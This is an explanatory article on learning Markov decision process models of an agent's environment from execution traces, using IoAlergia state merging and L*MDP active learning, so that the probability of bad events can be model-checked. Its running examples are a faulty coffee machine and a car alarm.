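# Learning stochastic environment models from execution traces for model checking: state merging and active automata learning

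## Checking an agent against a learned model of its environment

Model checking is a verification method in which a program exhaustively calculates whether a mathematical model of a system has a precisely stated property. When the system involves chance, the result is a probability, and the method is called probabilistic model checking. Engineers use it mostly on communication protocols and randomised algorithms, but it also suits agents, such as a warehouse robot or a language model that operates software. Before deploying an agent, its developer would like to know how likely it is that something bad happens within the next k steps.

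The calculation needs a model of the agent's environment, meaning whatever the agent acts on, and often nobody has written one. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, observed that accurate, up-to-date documentation rarely exists for legacy software or third-party components. However, records of the system's inputs and outputs either exist already or can be produced by running it for a while. Learning a stochastic environment model means finding a finite probabilistic model that could have produced those records and that a model checker can read. How useful the model is for safety depends on how close its probabilities of bad events are to the true ones.

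### Inputs, outputs and states

At each turn, the agent picks an input from a finite set and the environment returns an output from another finite set. The same input in the same situation may produce different outputs on different occasions. An input and the output that follows it make a step. A trace records a run as an alternating sequence of outputs and inputs. It starts with the output the environment shows before the first input and ends with the last output.

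*L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)* (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) introduces its learning algorithm with a faulty coffee machine, a small example that recurs in this literature. The machine has two inputs, coin and button, and three outputs, init, beep and coffee. It beeps when it gets a coin. If the customer then presses the button, the machine provides coffee with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it resets and keeps the money.

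| Current state | After the button | After a coin |
|---|---|---|
| init | init | beep |
| beep | coffee (0.8) or init (0.2) | beep |
| coffee | init | beep |

One possible trace is init, coin, beep, button, init, coin, beep, button, coffee. (The machine is a little better in the journal version, Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2021), in *L*-based learning of Markov decision processes (extended version)*, where coffee comes nine times in ten.)

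The table describes a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states, finite sets of inputs and outputs, an initial state q₀, a function L that labels each state with one output, and a transition function δ. For a state q and an input i, δ(q, i) is a probability distribution over the next state. For example, δ(beep, button) gives coffee a probability of 0.8 and init a probability of 0.2. The MDP does not determine which input comes next. Verification researchers call this open choice nondeterminism, to distinguish it from the randomness in δ. Tappler and colleagues also require every state to accept every input, so that a tester can send any input at any time. Mao and colleagues allow the environment to refuse some inputs, provided it returns a special error output when it does.

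Both groups learn only deterministic MDPs, whose transitions can still be probabilistic despite the name. An MDP is deterministic when the current state, the input and the next output together determine the next state. Formally, if δ(q, i) gives positive probability to two different states, those states have different labels. The coffee machine meets this condition because coffee and init are different labels. It would not if pressing the button could lead to either of two coffee states with the same output, one with beans left in the hopper and one without, because the output would not show which state the machine had reached. In a deterministic MDP, every trace that can occur leads to exactly one state, and the learning algorithms rely on this to reconstruct states from traces. However, environments with hidden variables are common, and a deterministic MDP that reproduces the behaviour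 of one may need many more states than the original, sometimes infinitely many.

### Bounded reachability, until, and the choice of inputs

Bounded reachability, written F≤k bad, is the event that a run reaches a state labelled bad within k steps. The bound counts transitions, according to *The P operator*, a manual page for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, so F≤4 covers the starting state and the four states after it. The probability of staying safe for k steps is one minus the probability of F≤k bad.

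The until property A U B is the event that B becomes true at some point and A holds at every step before that. The bounded form, A U≤k B, also requires B to become true within k steps. A typical example is one component failing while another is still working. Reachability is the special case in which A is always true.

These events have probabilities only once we specify how the inputs are chosen. A scheduler, also called a strategy or adversary, is a rule that chooses the next input based on the history so far, possibly at random. An agent's policy is a scheduler. For a given event, Pmax is the highest probability any scheduler can achieve, and Pmin is the lowest.

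### Working backwards from the last step

There are far too many schedulers to try one by one, even on a coffee machine. Fortunately nobody has to. Let V(q, ℓ) be the highest probability of seeing coffee when the machine is in state q and ℓ steps remain. In the coffee state V is 1, however many steps remain. In the other states V(q, 0) is 0, because time has run out. For every other case,

V(q, ℓ) = max over inputs i of Σ over next states q′ of δ(q, i)(q′) · V(q′, ℓ − 1).

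For each input, the recursion averages the values of the possible next states with one step fewer to go, and then it takes the best input. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the general form of this recursion, for bounded until, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*.

With one step left at beep, pressing the button gives 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8, and inserting another coin cannot produce coffee in time, so V(beep, 1) = 0.8. Neither input can produce coffee from init in a single step, so V(init, 1) = 0. With two steps left at init, a customer can insert a coin and reach beep with one step left, so V(init, 2) = 0.8. With three steps left at beep, pressing the button produces coffee immediately with probability 0.8. If the machine resets instead, there is still time for another coin and another press, which brings the total probability to 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.96.

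| Steps left | V at init | V at beep | V at coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1 |

So Pmax(F≤2 coffee) is 0.8 and Pmax(F≤4 coffee) is 0.96. Every two further steps allow one more attempt, and after 2m steps the probability is 1 − 0.2ᵐ. With no limit on steps, it is 1.

An until property on the same machine behaves quite differently. Take a customer who has already paid, so that the machine is in beep, and ask for the probability of coffee without a reset first: (not init) U≤k coffee. The recursion is the same except that init now has value 0 at every ℓ, since reaching it breaks the condition. The button gives 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.8, while another coin only postpones the decision. The answer is 0.8 for every k from 1 upwards, and extra time is worthless. (Asked at the very start, before the coin,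 the same property has probability 0, because the starting state itself carries the label init.)

The best input in a state can depend on how many steps remain. In an example from Forejt and colleagues, an agent must carry out a task. After a preparatory step, it chooses between two procedures. The safe one succeeds with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the agent to the start. The risky one succeeds or fails for good with equal probability. With four steps available, the best plan is to try the safe procedure first and, if the agent returns to the start, use the risky one the second time. This plan succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for always choosing the risky procedure and 0.48 for always choosing the safe one. With unlimited steps, the best plan is to choose the safe procedure on every visit, which succeeds with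 probability 0.75. A scheduler for a bounded property may therefore need to count steps, whereas a fixed choice per state is enough for unbounded reachability.

Bounded properties can also be checked more accurately. Working back k steps gives the exact answer, up to rounding. For an unbounded property, the usual method, value iteration, repeats the same calculation until the numbers almost stop changing, which doesn't guarantee that they are close to the true values. In the task example, Forejt and colleagues stop when no value changes by more than 0.001 and get 0.74849. The exact answer is 0.75, so the error is about 0.0015.

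Each backward step visits every transition in the model once. The largest model in a comparison by Forejt and colleagues had almost 1.9 million states, and value iteration took 16.6 seconds on a machine with 8 GB of memory. A much smaller model, with 166,016 states, took more than ten minutes for one property because it needed about 91,000 rounds. Once a model exists, answering a question about the next ten or hundred steps usually takes little computation, and getting the model is the harder part.

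### What any agent could cause, and what this agent will cause

The figure of 0.96 depends only on the coffee machine, so it applies to every user. If coffee stands for some bad event, Pmax(F≤4 coffee) bounds the risk from every agent, including those not yet trained. If the bound is low, the developer can change the policy without checking that event again. A high bound is much less informative, because a particular agent may never take the actions that lead to the event. Pmin(F≤4 coffee) is 0 because a customer can always keep the coin.

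The bound is also attainable in a deterministic MDP. An agent that knows the model can work out the current state from the outputs it has seen, so it has all the information the best scheduler uses. This argument would fail if states were hidden, and an optimum over schedulers with access to the state could then overstate what any real agent can achieve.

Predicting how a particular agent will behave requires using its own policy in place of the maximum. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, in which each state has a single distribution over next states. An agent that inserts a coin or presses the button with equal probability at every step gets coffee within two steps only if it chooses the coin, then the button, and the machine works. The probability of this is 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.2. For four steps, running the recursion with averages instead of maxima gives 0.56. An agent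 that inserts a coin whenever the machine shows init and presses the button whenever it beeps gets coffee with probability 0.8 within two steps and 0.96 within four, the optimum in both cases.

If the agent has memory, the chain may need more states than the environment model. For example, if a customer tries to pay once and never tries again after a reset, the machine is in init both before the attempt and after the reset, but the customer acts differently, so the chain needs two versions of init. In general, each state of the chain pairs an environment state with the contents of the agent's memory. If the agent's choices depend on its entire history, the chain's states are the histories themselves. When there are too many states to enumerate, one can run the agent many times and count the runs that satisfy the property, as in statistical model checking.

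The difference between the two calculations matters just as much for learning. For a trace of n steps, with qⱼ for the state after step j and s for the scheduler, the probability is a product:

P(trace) = ∏ for j = 1 to n of s(history before step j)(iⱼ) · δ(qⱼ₋₁, iⱼ)(qⱼ).

Every step contributes one factor from the agent, s, and one from the environment, δ. A learner cannot separate the two if the log contains only the outputs. Under the coin-tossing agent, a beep leads to coffee with probability 0.4, to another beep with probability 0.5 and to init with probability 0.1. A second machine could ignore its inputs and move between its three states with the same probabilities that the coin-tossing agent produces on the first machine. The two machines' outputs would then be statistically identical under that agent, but Pmax(F≤2 coffee) is 0.8 on the first machine and 0.2 on the second. A Markov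 chain learned from those outputs would correctly predict this agent's future but would be useless for predicting what an agent that chose its inputs better could do.

Mao and colleagues make a related argument for learning MDPs. A Markov chain can build in the average behaviour of whatever supplies the inputs, but a system open to interaction needs guarantees for all the surroundings in which it might operate. (Their vocabulary runs the other way round: what they learn is the "system", and the "environment" is the source of inputs, here the agent.)

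Recording the inputs removes much of the confusion, because the learner can then count outputs separately for each input. For example, it can calculate the fraction of times that coffee came when the button was pressed after a beep. The agent's habits don't affect that fraction, but they do determine which fractions the learner can estimate. A customer who pays at init, presses at beep and pays again after coffee tries only three of the machine's six combinations of state and input. If a second coin at beep permanently jammed the machine, that customer's traces would be the same as they are now, however many were collected. An agent retrained to insert coins faster would soon cause the jam. Mao and colleagues therefore require a fair scheduler for data collection, one that chooses every input infinitely often as the data grow. Choosing inputs uniformly at random meets this requirement, but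 the logs of a competent agent with settled habits generally do not.

### Learning from given traces and learning by choosing inputs

Any learner of this kind sees outputs and has to infer states. Tappler and colleagues treat two traces as leading to the same state if they end in the same output and every later sequence of inputs has the same distribution of results. For the coffee machine, the labels alone identify the states. Where hundreds of states show the same output, the learner has to distinguish them by what happens afterwards, using only finitely many observations. State merging does this with a fixed set of traces, so the model omits any behaviour missing from them. The method descends from Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994 for strings produced by a random source without inputs. Mao and colleagues added inputs in 2012 and named the result IoAlergia.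 Active learning goes back to Dana Angluin's 1987 L* algorithm, which learns a formal language by asking a teacher whether particular strings belong to it and whether a proposed automaton is right. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample and the learner tries again. A real environment has no such teacher, so L*MDP, the descendant that Tappler and colleagues built for MDPs, replaces the questions with experiments. It chooses inputs, runs the environment and directs further runs towards behaviour it has not yet covered well. This requires an environment that someone can run and restart at will. Where each trial is slow or dangerous, existing logs may be the only data available.

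## How state merging builds a model from recorded traces

State merging first arranges the recorded traces into a tree, with a separate node for each distinct history. Many of these nodes represent the same state of the environment, reached by different routes, so the tree is far larger than the model needs to be. IoAlergia shrinks it by comparing what happened after each node and merging nodes with similar futures.

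Each output of the coffee machine has so far identified its state, so the example needs a small change. Suppose that a second coin at beep jams the machine permanently, as imagined earlier, and that a jammed machine keeps showing beep whatever the customer does. The true model then has four states, two of which show beep. Suppose also that someone has a log of 200 customers, all of whom paid before pressing anything.

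### From log to tree

IoAlergia first enters all the traces into a prefix tree. Two traces follow the same path from the root for as long as they agree, and they branch at the first difference. Every node carries an output and every edge an input. The algorithm also keeps a count f(s, i, o) for each edge, which is the number of traces that start with the history s and continue with input i and output o. Adding these counts over all outputs gives f(s, i), the number of times anyone tried input i after history s. The 200 traces produce nine nodes:

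```
A init
└── coin → B beep (200)
    ├── button → C coffee (79)
    ├── button → D init (21)
    │   └── coin → F beep (21)
    │       ├── button → H coffee (16)
    │       └── button → I init (5)
    └── coin → E beep (100)
        └── button → G beep (100)
```

Of the 200 customers, 100 pressed the button after the first beep. Of these, 79 got coffee and 21 lost their money. All 21 paid and pressed the button again, and 16 got coffee. The other 100 customers put in a second coin, pressed the button, heard another beep and left.

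Dividing each count by the total for its input already gives an MDP. At B, for example, the button leads to coffee with probability 79/100. But this MDP stops where the traces stop, so it cannot be used to check properties of longer runs. It also splits the evidence about a single machine state across several nodes. B and F are the same state of the machine, but each has its own estimate of the chance of coffee, based on 100 presses at B and only 21 at F.

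### Red nodes, blue nodes and merging

The algorithm colours nodes to track its progress. Red nodes are accepted as separate states of the final model, and at the start only the root is red. Blue nodes are the non-red children of red nodes. In each round, the algorithm takes the first blue node in a fixed order (here, alphabetical) and compares it with the red nodes one by one. If the blue node passes the compatibility test with a red node, the algorithm merges the two. If it fails against all of them, it turns red and its children turn blue. The algorithm ends when no blue nodes are left.

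Two nodes are compatible if they meet three conditions:

1. They have the same output.
2. For every input i and output o, the frequencies f(s, i, o)/f(s, i) at the two nodes are close enough to pass a statistical test.
3. Every pair of children that follows the same input and output is compatible too.

The third condition makes the test recursive, since the children's children must also match, and so on down the tree. A single failure anywhere below the two nodes prevents the merge.

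In the run on the coffee log, with the test's parameter ε set to 0.05, B turns red because its label, beep, differs from the root's label, init. C also turns red because no red node has the label coffee yet.

D is labeled init, like the root A. Every customer who paid at either node heard a beep, so the frequencies agree there. The test then compares their children, B and F. The button gave coffee in 79 of 100 cases at B (0.79) and in 16 of 21 at F (0.76). With so few observations at F, the test allows a difference of up to 0.43. One level further down, C matches H and D matches I, with no conflicting counts, so D passes the test.

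To merge D into A, the algorithm first redirects the edge from B to D so that it leads to A. This creates a loop, because a reset now returns the machine to init. The algorithm then folds D's subtree into A's by adding each count to its counterpart. The coin count at A rises to 200 + 21 = 221. F merges into B, where the button now has 79 + 16 = 95 coffees and 21 + 5 = 26 resets. H merges into C and I into A, so the model has four fewer nodes.

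E is the jammed machine. It shows beep, so it could only merge with B. But the button never produced a beep at B and always did at E. This difference of 1 is well above the 0.27 that the test allows for 100 observations on each side, so E turns red.

That leaves G, the beep that customers heard after pressing the button on a jammed machine. G is really the same state as E, but the algorithm compares it with B first. Because nobody did anything at G, it has no counts to conflict with B's, so the algorithm merges G into B.

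Finally, the algorithm divides the counts by their totals to get probabilities:

| Learned state | After the button | After a coin |
|---|---|---|
| A (init) | no data | B (1) |
| B (beep) | C (0.785) or A (0.215) | E (1) |
| C (coffee) | no data | no data |
| E (beep, jammed) | B (1), which is false | no data |

The model has the right number of states but one false transition, in which pressing the button repairs a jammed machine. A second press then gives coffee with probability 0.785, when the true probability is 0. The log contains no evidence against the repair, because every customer left as soon as the machine stopped responding. Mao and colleagues therefore assume that the length of a recording is independent of what happens in it, and in particular that recording does not stop when the system fails. They make an exception for a failure that is permanent and has its own output. A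 log that always ends with the incident violates this assumption whenever the failed state looks like a healthy one.

### The Hoeffding test

Suppose an output followed an input f₁ times out of n₁ at one node and f₂ times out of n₂ at another. The two frequencies pass if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

They also pass whenever n₁ or n₂ is 0.

The formula comes from Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. In n independent trials with true probability p, the observed frequency differs from p by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for t gives √(1/n) · √(½ ln(2/ε)), which is one node's share of the threshold. If both nodes have the same true probability, their frequencies can differ by more than the threshold only when at least one of them is off by more than its share, which happens with probability at most 2ε. The journal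 version of the IoAlergia work, *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2016), therefore gives the significance level as 2ε, whereas the 2012 paper gave it as ε.

At ε = 0.05 the factor √(½ ln(2/ε)) is about 1.358, which gives these thresholds:

| Observations at each node | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 7 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 |
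| 10,000 | 0.027 |

With n observations at each node, a difference of d exceeds the threshold once n is greater than 2 ln(2/ε)/d². If the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, the test therefore needs about 740 observations of each node to distinguish a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.7, and about 74,000 to distinguish 0.80 from 0.79. In practice, the observed difference varies by chance, so with 740 observations the test distinguishes 0.8 from 0.7 only about half the time. Distinguishing them 95% of the time takes about 1,400.

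An observation here is one use of a particular input at a particular node of the original tree, so the number of traces required is much higher than the number of observations. If a tester chooses between two inputs at random, at most an eighth of the traces on average reach a given node three inputs deep, and the tester tries a given input next in half of those. Collecting 740 observations of that input at that node therefore takes about 12,000 traces, even if every output along the way is certain.

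The test strongly favours merging. If two nodes both have a true probability of 0.8 and 100 observations each, the difference between their frequencies has a standard deviation of about 0.057, so the threshold of 0.27 is almost five standard deviations. The test would wrongly separate these nodes a few times in a million, although the formal guarantee only limits this to one time in ten. Wrong separations need to be this rare because comparing two subtrees means running the test for every input and output at every pair of nodes, and one false difference is enough to keep apart two nodes that belong together.

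Nodes with little data pass the test almost automatically. Two frequencies cannot differ by more than 1, and the threshold is above 1 when each node has seven or fewer observations. A node with a single observation passes against any partner, however much data the partner has. Even if two customers in the coffee log had pressed the button again at G and each heard a beep, G would still have been wrongly merged with B, because the threshold for 2 and 100 observations is 1.10. A third such customer would have lowered the threshold to 0.92, so G would have failed against B and correctly merged with E.

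The counts shrink as the traces branch and end, so much of a typical tree consists of such poorly observed nodes. IoAlergia merges nodes unless it finds evidence against the merge, so its models tend to be too small when data are scarce. Merging also pools the counts. If a dangerous state with two observations merges into a safe one with a thousand, the danger almost disappears from the model. But if nodes without data could never merge, every leaf of the tree would remain a separate state, and the 2016 convergence proof explicitly requires that empty samples pass the compatibility test.

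An earlier algorithm from the same group merged states even more readily. In *Learning Probabilistic Automata for Model Checking*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2011) learned Markov chains, which have no inputs. Their test compared the probabilities of whole continuations instead of single steps, and its threshold was the sum of √(6α ln n / n) over the two nodes, where n is the number of observations at each node. At α = 1 and 1,000 observations per node, the threshold is 0.41, almost five times IoAlergia's at ε = 0.05. Their convergence proof requires α above 1, though they noted that smaller values might give better models on small datasets.

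### Inputs that the environment refuses

A rejected button press is evidence about the state, whereas if nobody pressed the button at a node, the counts there contain no information about the button. When the environment rejects an input, it returns the error output that Mao and colleagues require, written err, and stays in the same state.

The tree stores a count of these refusals but has no separate nodes for them. After an err, the trace continues from the same node. A random tester may try the same refused input several times in a row, so the number of inputs at a node can exceed the number of traces that reached it.

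The compatibility test treats err like any other output. The frequency of err for the button input is 0 in a state that accepts the button and 1 in a state that refuses it. At ε = 0.05, eight attempts at each node are enough for the test to distinguish the two states, but with seven at each they still pass as compatible.

### Choosing ε

A smaller ε raises the threshold, so more nodes merge and the model gets smaller. Distinguishing a probability of 0.8 from one of 0.7 takes about 280 observations per node at ε = 0.5 and about 1,520 at ε = 0.001. At ε = 2 the threshold is 0, and two nodes merge only when one of them has no data to compare.

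Mao and colleagues run the algorithm with different values of ε and score each resulting model A on the data S with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

BIC(A | S) = log P_A(S) − ½ · |A| · log N.

Here P_A(S) is the probability that the model assigns to the log, |A| is the number of states times the number of inputs times the number of outputs, and N is the number of symbols in the log. The first term rewards fit to the data, and the second penalises model size.

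The coffee example has two inputs and three outputs, so each state adds six parameters. The log contains 1,284 symbols, so the penalty for one more state is ½ · 6 · ln 1,284, or about 21.5. Treating the jammed machine and the working one as a single beep state would lower the log-likelihood by about 152, so BIC clearly favours keeping them separate. But BIC cannot correct the false repair, because a model in which the jam is permanent also has four states and assigns exactly the same probability to this log.

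A golden section search looks for the best ε. It keeps an interval that should contain the best value, evaluates two points inside it and discards the part beyond the worse one. Each new point requires another complete run of the learner. On the slot machines, the search typically took 14 to 19 iterations. The exact value mattered little. On the smallest machine with the smallest dataset, every ε from 0.002 to about 0.155 gave the same best-scoring model.

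BIC measures how well a model predicts the log as a whole. A state that few traces visit can improve this prediction only slightly, so the penalty for including it may outweigh the improvement, even if the state leads to the bad event. For rare failures, an ε above the BIC optimum may therefore be safer, although it produces a larger model.

### Variants in the AALpy framework

After a merge, later tests could use either the counts in the original tree or the pooled counts in the current model. IoAlergia keeps an unmodified copy of the tree and always tests on that. Pooled counts would give each test more data, but the statistical argument behind the test requires independent samples. As Mao and colleagues explained in 2016, pooled counts are no longer independent, because the algorithm pools them only after finding that they agree. When Mao and colleagues tried both methods in a few experiments,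 the models and running times differed only slightly.

In 2025 this choice became one of several settings in AALpy, an open-source Python library that had until then focused on active learning. In *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, von Berg and Aichernig (2025) added a general framework for state merging. The framework builds the tree, manages the red and blue nodes, and carries out any further merges that a merge requires among the nodes below. The user supplies a function that decides whether two nodes are compatible and, optionally, one that scores a proposed merge. Implementing IoAlergia then takes about twenty lines of code. The framework learned deterministic automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, although speed was not the main aim.

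The scoring function changes the order of the merges. Plain IoAlergia accepts the first red node that passes. With scores, the algorithm first turns a blue node red if it has no compatible partner. When no such nodes are left, it scores all the remaining pairs of red and blue nodes and performs the best merge. One useful score is the number of node pairs that the test compared on the way down the two subtrees, which measures the amount of evidence for the merge. A merge that passed fifty comparisons then takes precedence over one that passed because there was almost nothing to compare. This score would not have helped with G in the coffee log, because nothing lies below G and both possible merges would have scored the same.

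One experiment compared several variants on a simulated car alarm. One input locks or unlocks the car, another opens or closes its doors, and the output is either alarm or no alarm. The alarm system is faulty and, 10% of the time, fails to register that someone has closed the doors of a locked car. The learners received 200 traces of 10 to 20 steps with random inputs, and ε was 0.05.

| Variant | Change | Result |
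|---|---|---|
| IoAlergia | none | Wrong by one state, after merging too aggressively |
| Current counts | Tests use the pooled counts of the current model | No improvement |
| Evidence score | The best-supported merge goes first | Closer to the true structure, but still confuses different physical states of the car |
| Evidence score and current counts | Both changes together | One mistake |
| Domain knowledge | Nodes merge only if the car is in the same physical state | The same single mistake |

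The variant with domain knowledge uses the fact that each lock input switches the car between locked and unlocked, and each door input switches it between open and closed. Whether each input has been used an odd or even number of times therefore determines the car's physical state, and a few lines of code prevent merges between nodes whose physical states differ. A developer who knew that jams are permanent could similarly protect the coffee model by forbidding any merge between a node before the second coin and a node after it.

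The remaining mistake in the two best models was that they merged the faulty armed state with the armed state that works correctly, so they contain less information about how to reproduce the fault. Another algorithm, which assumes a deterministic system and treats rare deviations as recording errors, learned a correct model of a car alarm without the fault. This was a rough comparison on a single small dataset, and with enough data all the IoAlergia variants tested can recover the correct structure.

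None of these variants undoes a merge, so an early mistake stays in the model and affects later merges. *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (Baumgartner and Verwer, 2026) addresses this for logs that arrive continuously. Its algorithm learns probabilistic automata without inputs, using the same Hoeffding test, and adds detail only below nodes that enough traces have reached. After each batch of traces, it merges what it can, saves the result as its current model and undoes all the merges. When the next batch arrives, it repeats only the earlier merges that still pass the test with the additional data.

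On 48 benchmark problems, Alergia's test gave much larger errors when the algorithm could only postpone merges until it had enough data than when it could also undo them. Undoing merges added little to the running time, which rose from 37 to 51 seconds. The best streaming version was somewhat less accurate than learning from the complete log at once, but it needed far less memory. On the most demanding of the seven problems with reported memory use, peak memory fell from 3.1 GB to 123 MB.

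## How active learning builds a model by querying the environment

The coffee model would not have included the false repair if the log had contained three more button presses on jammed machines. An active learner could have collected this data by jamming a machine and pressing the button.

*Introduction to Active Automata Learning from a Practical Perspective* (Steffen, Howar and Merten, 2011) divides active learning into two alternating phases. Exploration produces a provisional model, called a hypothesis, and testing compares it with the actual system.

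Before presenting L\*MDP, Tappler and colleagues describe an exact algorithm whose teacher has access to the environment's true probabilities. This algorithm can't run on a real environment, but it is much simpler than L\*MDP, and most parts of L\*MDP are statistical versions of parts of the exact algorithm.

### An observation table with exact answers

L\* stores the teacher's answers in an observation table. Each row stands for the beginning of a word and each column for an ending, and each cell records whether the combined word belongs to the language. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) gives the example of the language whose words consist of the pair ab repeated an even number of times. The cell in row a and column b records "no" because ab contains the pair only once.

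In the exact algorithm for MDPs, the rows of the table are traces and the columns are continuations. A continuation starts and ends with an input and specifies the outputs in between. The simplest continuations are single inputs, such as "button". A longer one is "coin, beep, button", which means inserting a coin and, if the machine beeps, pressing the button. Each cell contains the probability distribution of the next output, since a yes or no is not enough when the environment involves chance.

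The teacher answers two kinds of query. In an output distribution query, the learner gives a trace and one further input, and the teacher returns the exact distribution of the next output. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms that it behaves exactly like the environment or returns a counterexample. A counterexample is a trace and an input after which the hypothesis and the environment have different output distributions.

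Two rows are equal if their traces end in the same output and all their cells agree. The learner treats equal rows as the same state. This is only an approximation, because the table has finitely many columns and may lack the continuation that would tell two states apart.

The table has short rows and long rows. The short rows identify the states. Each long row extends a short trace by one input and one output that can follow it, which shows where a transition leads. Before the learner can build a hypothesis, the table must meet two conditions:

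- It must be closed, so that every long row equals some short row. Otherwise, a transition would lead to a state that the model does not have. The learner repairs this by turning the unmatched long row into a short one.
- It must be consistent, so that if two short rows are equal, extending both by the same input and output gives equal rows again. Otherwise, one state would have two different successors for the same input and output. The learner repairs this by adding a column that tells the two apart.

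For the original coffee machine, which never jams, the learner starts with a single short row, init, and two columns, button and coin. The long row "init, button, init" equals the first row. The long row "init, coin, beep" ends in an output that no short row has, so it becomes short. One of its extensions ends in coffee. The cells of that row are the same as those of init, since after coffee the button leads to init and a coin leads to beep, but the last output is different. It therefore becomes the third short row, and the table is closed:

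| Trace | Row | After the button | After a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| init | short | init 1 | beep 1 |
| init, coin, beep | short | coffee 0.8, init 0.2 | beep 1 |
| init, coin, beep, button, coffee | short | init 1 | beep 1 |
| init, button, init | long | init 1 | beep 1 |
| init, coin, beep, button, init | long | init 1 | beep 1 |
| init, coin, beep, coin, beep | long | coffee 0.8, init 0.2 | beep 1 |
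| init, coin, beep, button, coffee, button, init | long | init 1 | beep 1 |
| init, coin, beep, button, coffee, coin, beep | long | coffee 0.8, init 0.2 | beep 1 |

Every distinct short row becomes a state, labelled with the last output of its trace. The cells under single inputs give the transition probabilities, and the matching rows give the destinations. For example, in the row "init, coin, beep", the button leads to init with probability 0.2. The trace extended by "button, init" has the same row as init, so this transition returns to the initial state. This model is the true machine, and the teacher confirms it at the first equivalence query.

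If a second coin jams the machine, the row "init, coin, beep, coin, beep" has beep with probability 1 in both cells. This row no longer equals the row for the first beep, so it becomes a fourth state. The table then needs a long row for what follows a button press on the jammed machine. That row also has beep in both cells, so the model correctly shows the jam as permanent. The customers' log had no data for this row.

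### How a counterexample adds a state

At first the columns contain only single inputs, so the table can miss differences that appear only after more than one input. Suppose the machine never jams, but pressing the button before paying runs its pump dry. The machine still shows init and beeps when it gets a coin, but the next button press after payment produces coffee with a probability of only 0.5. After that, the pump works normally. This machine has five states, because init and beep each have a normal version and a dry one.

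All 16 cells of the table above stay the same. The learner therefore proposes the three-state machine, and the teacher returns the counterexample "init, button, init, coin, beep, button". After this sequence, the hypothesis gives coffee a probability of 0.8, while the true probability is 0.5.

The learner adds every trace at the beginning of the counterexample to the short rows. Two of these are new, "init, button, init" and "init, button, init, coin, beep". The table is now inconsistent. The rows for init and "init, button, init" are equal, but after "coin, beep" they lead to rows with different probabilities of coffee. The learner repairs this with the column "coin, beep, button":

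| Short trace | Button | Coin | Coin, beep, button |
|---|---|---|---|
| init | init 1 | beep 1 | coffee 0.8, init 0.2 |
| init, button, init | init 1 | beep 1 | coffee 0.5, init 0.5 |
| init, coin, beep | coffee 0.8, init 0.2 | beep 1 | coffee 0.8, init 0.2 |
| init, button, init, coin, beep | coffee 0.5, init 0.5 | beep 1 | coffee 0.5, init 0.5 |
| init, coin, beep, button, coffee | init 1 | beep 1 | coffee 0.8, init 0.2 |

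There are now five different rows and five states, and the teacher confirms the next hypothesis.

This process always ends. Unequal rows belong to different states of the environment, so a hypothesis never has more states than the smallest correct model. Each hypothesis is also the smallest model that agrees with its table. A counterexample rules that model out, so the next hypothesis needs at least one more state. Learning an environment with n states therefore takes at most n − 1 counterexamples, and the final model is the smallest one that behaves exactly like the environment.

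### Replacing the teacher with tests

Other researchers had already extended L\* to probabilistic systems. For example, Tzeng's 1992 algorithm for Markov chains requires the exact probability that the system generates a given string, which a tester can only estimate. As far as Tappler and colleagues knew, L\*MDP was the first L\*-based algorithm for MDPs that works from tests alone.

It needs two operations. A reset returns the environment to its initial state and shows the first output. A step sends one input and returns the next output. The algorithm stores every trace it collects, and four queries replace the exact ones:

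| Query | What it does |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Counts how often each output followed a given trace and input |
| Completeness | Checks whether there are enough observations to use those counts |
| Refine | Runs new tests aimed at rarely observed traces |
| Equivalence | Runs new tests aimed at finding a counterexample, and returns one or "none" |

The table's cells now contain counts. An answer of "none" means only that the search found no counterexample, whereas the exact teacher's answer was a confirmation.

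An input counts as complete at a trace once it has been observed there a minimum number of times, set by the user. A low minimum can let chance differences create false states in the early hypotheses, while a high one requires many tests before the learner can tell any states apart. Once an input is complete, the algorithm also assumes that any output not yet observed there is impossible. Otherwise it would wait forever for data on traces that cannot occur.

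In each round, the algorithm closes the table, makes it consistent, builds a hypothesis and looks for a counterexample. It then runs a batch of refine tests and updates the counts. Each round produces a usable model, so a user with a limited testing budget can stop early. Most L\*-based algorithms do not allow this.

### Grouping rows around a representative

Estimated distributions are almost never exactly equal, so L\*MDP uses a statistical comparison. Two cells count as different only if both are complete and one of the following is true:

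- One cell contains an output that has never appeared in the other.
- The frequencies of some output differ by more than the Hoeffding threshold that IoAlergia uses.

The parameter α has the same role as IoAlergia's ε, and Tappler and colleagues set α to 0.05 in all their experiments. Two rows are compatible if they end in the same output and none of their cells differ.

Compatibility is not transitive. Suppose three traces end in beep, each with 100 observations of the button, and coffee followed in 90, 70 and 50 of them respectively. With a threshold of 0.27, the first row is compatible with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third are 0.4 apart. These rows therefore cannot be divided into states simply by grouping compatible rows.

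L\*MDP instead ranks the short rows by how many observations they have for single inputs. The row with the most observations becomes the representative of a state, and every compatible row joins it. Of the remaining rows, the one with the most observations becomes the next representative, and so on. A row compatible with several representatives therefore joins the one with the most observations. If the 70% row in the example has the most, all three rows form one state. If the 90% row has the most, the 70% row joins it and the 50% row forms a separate state.

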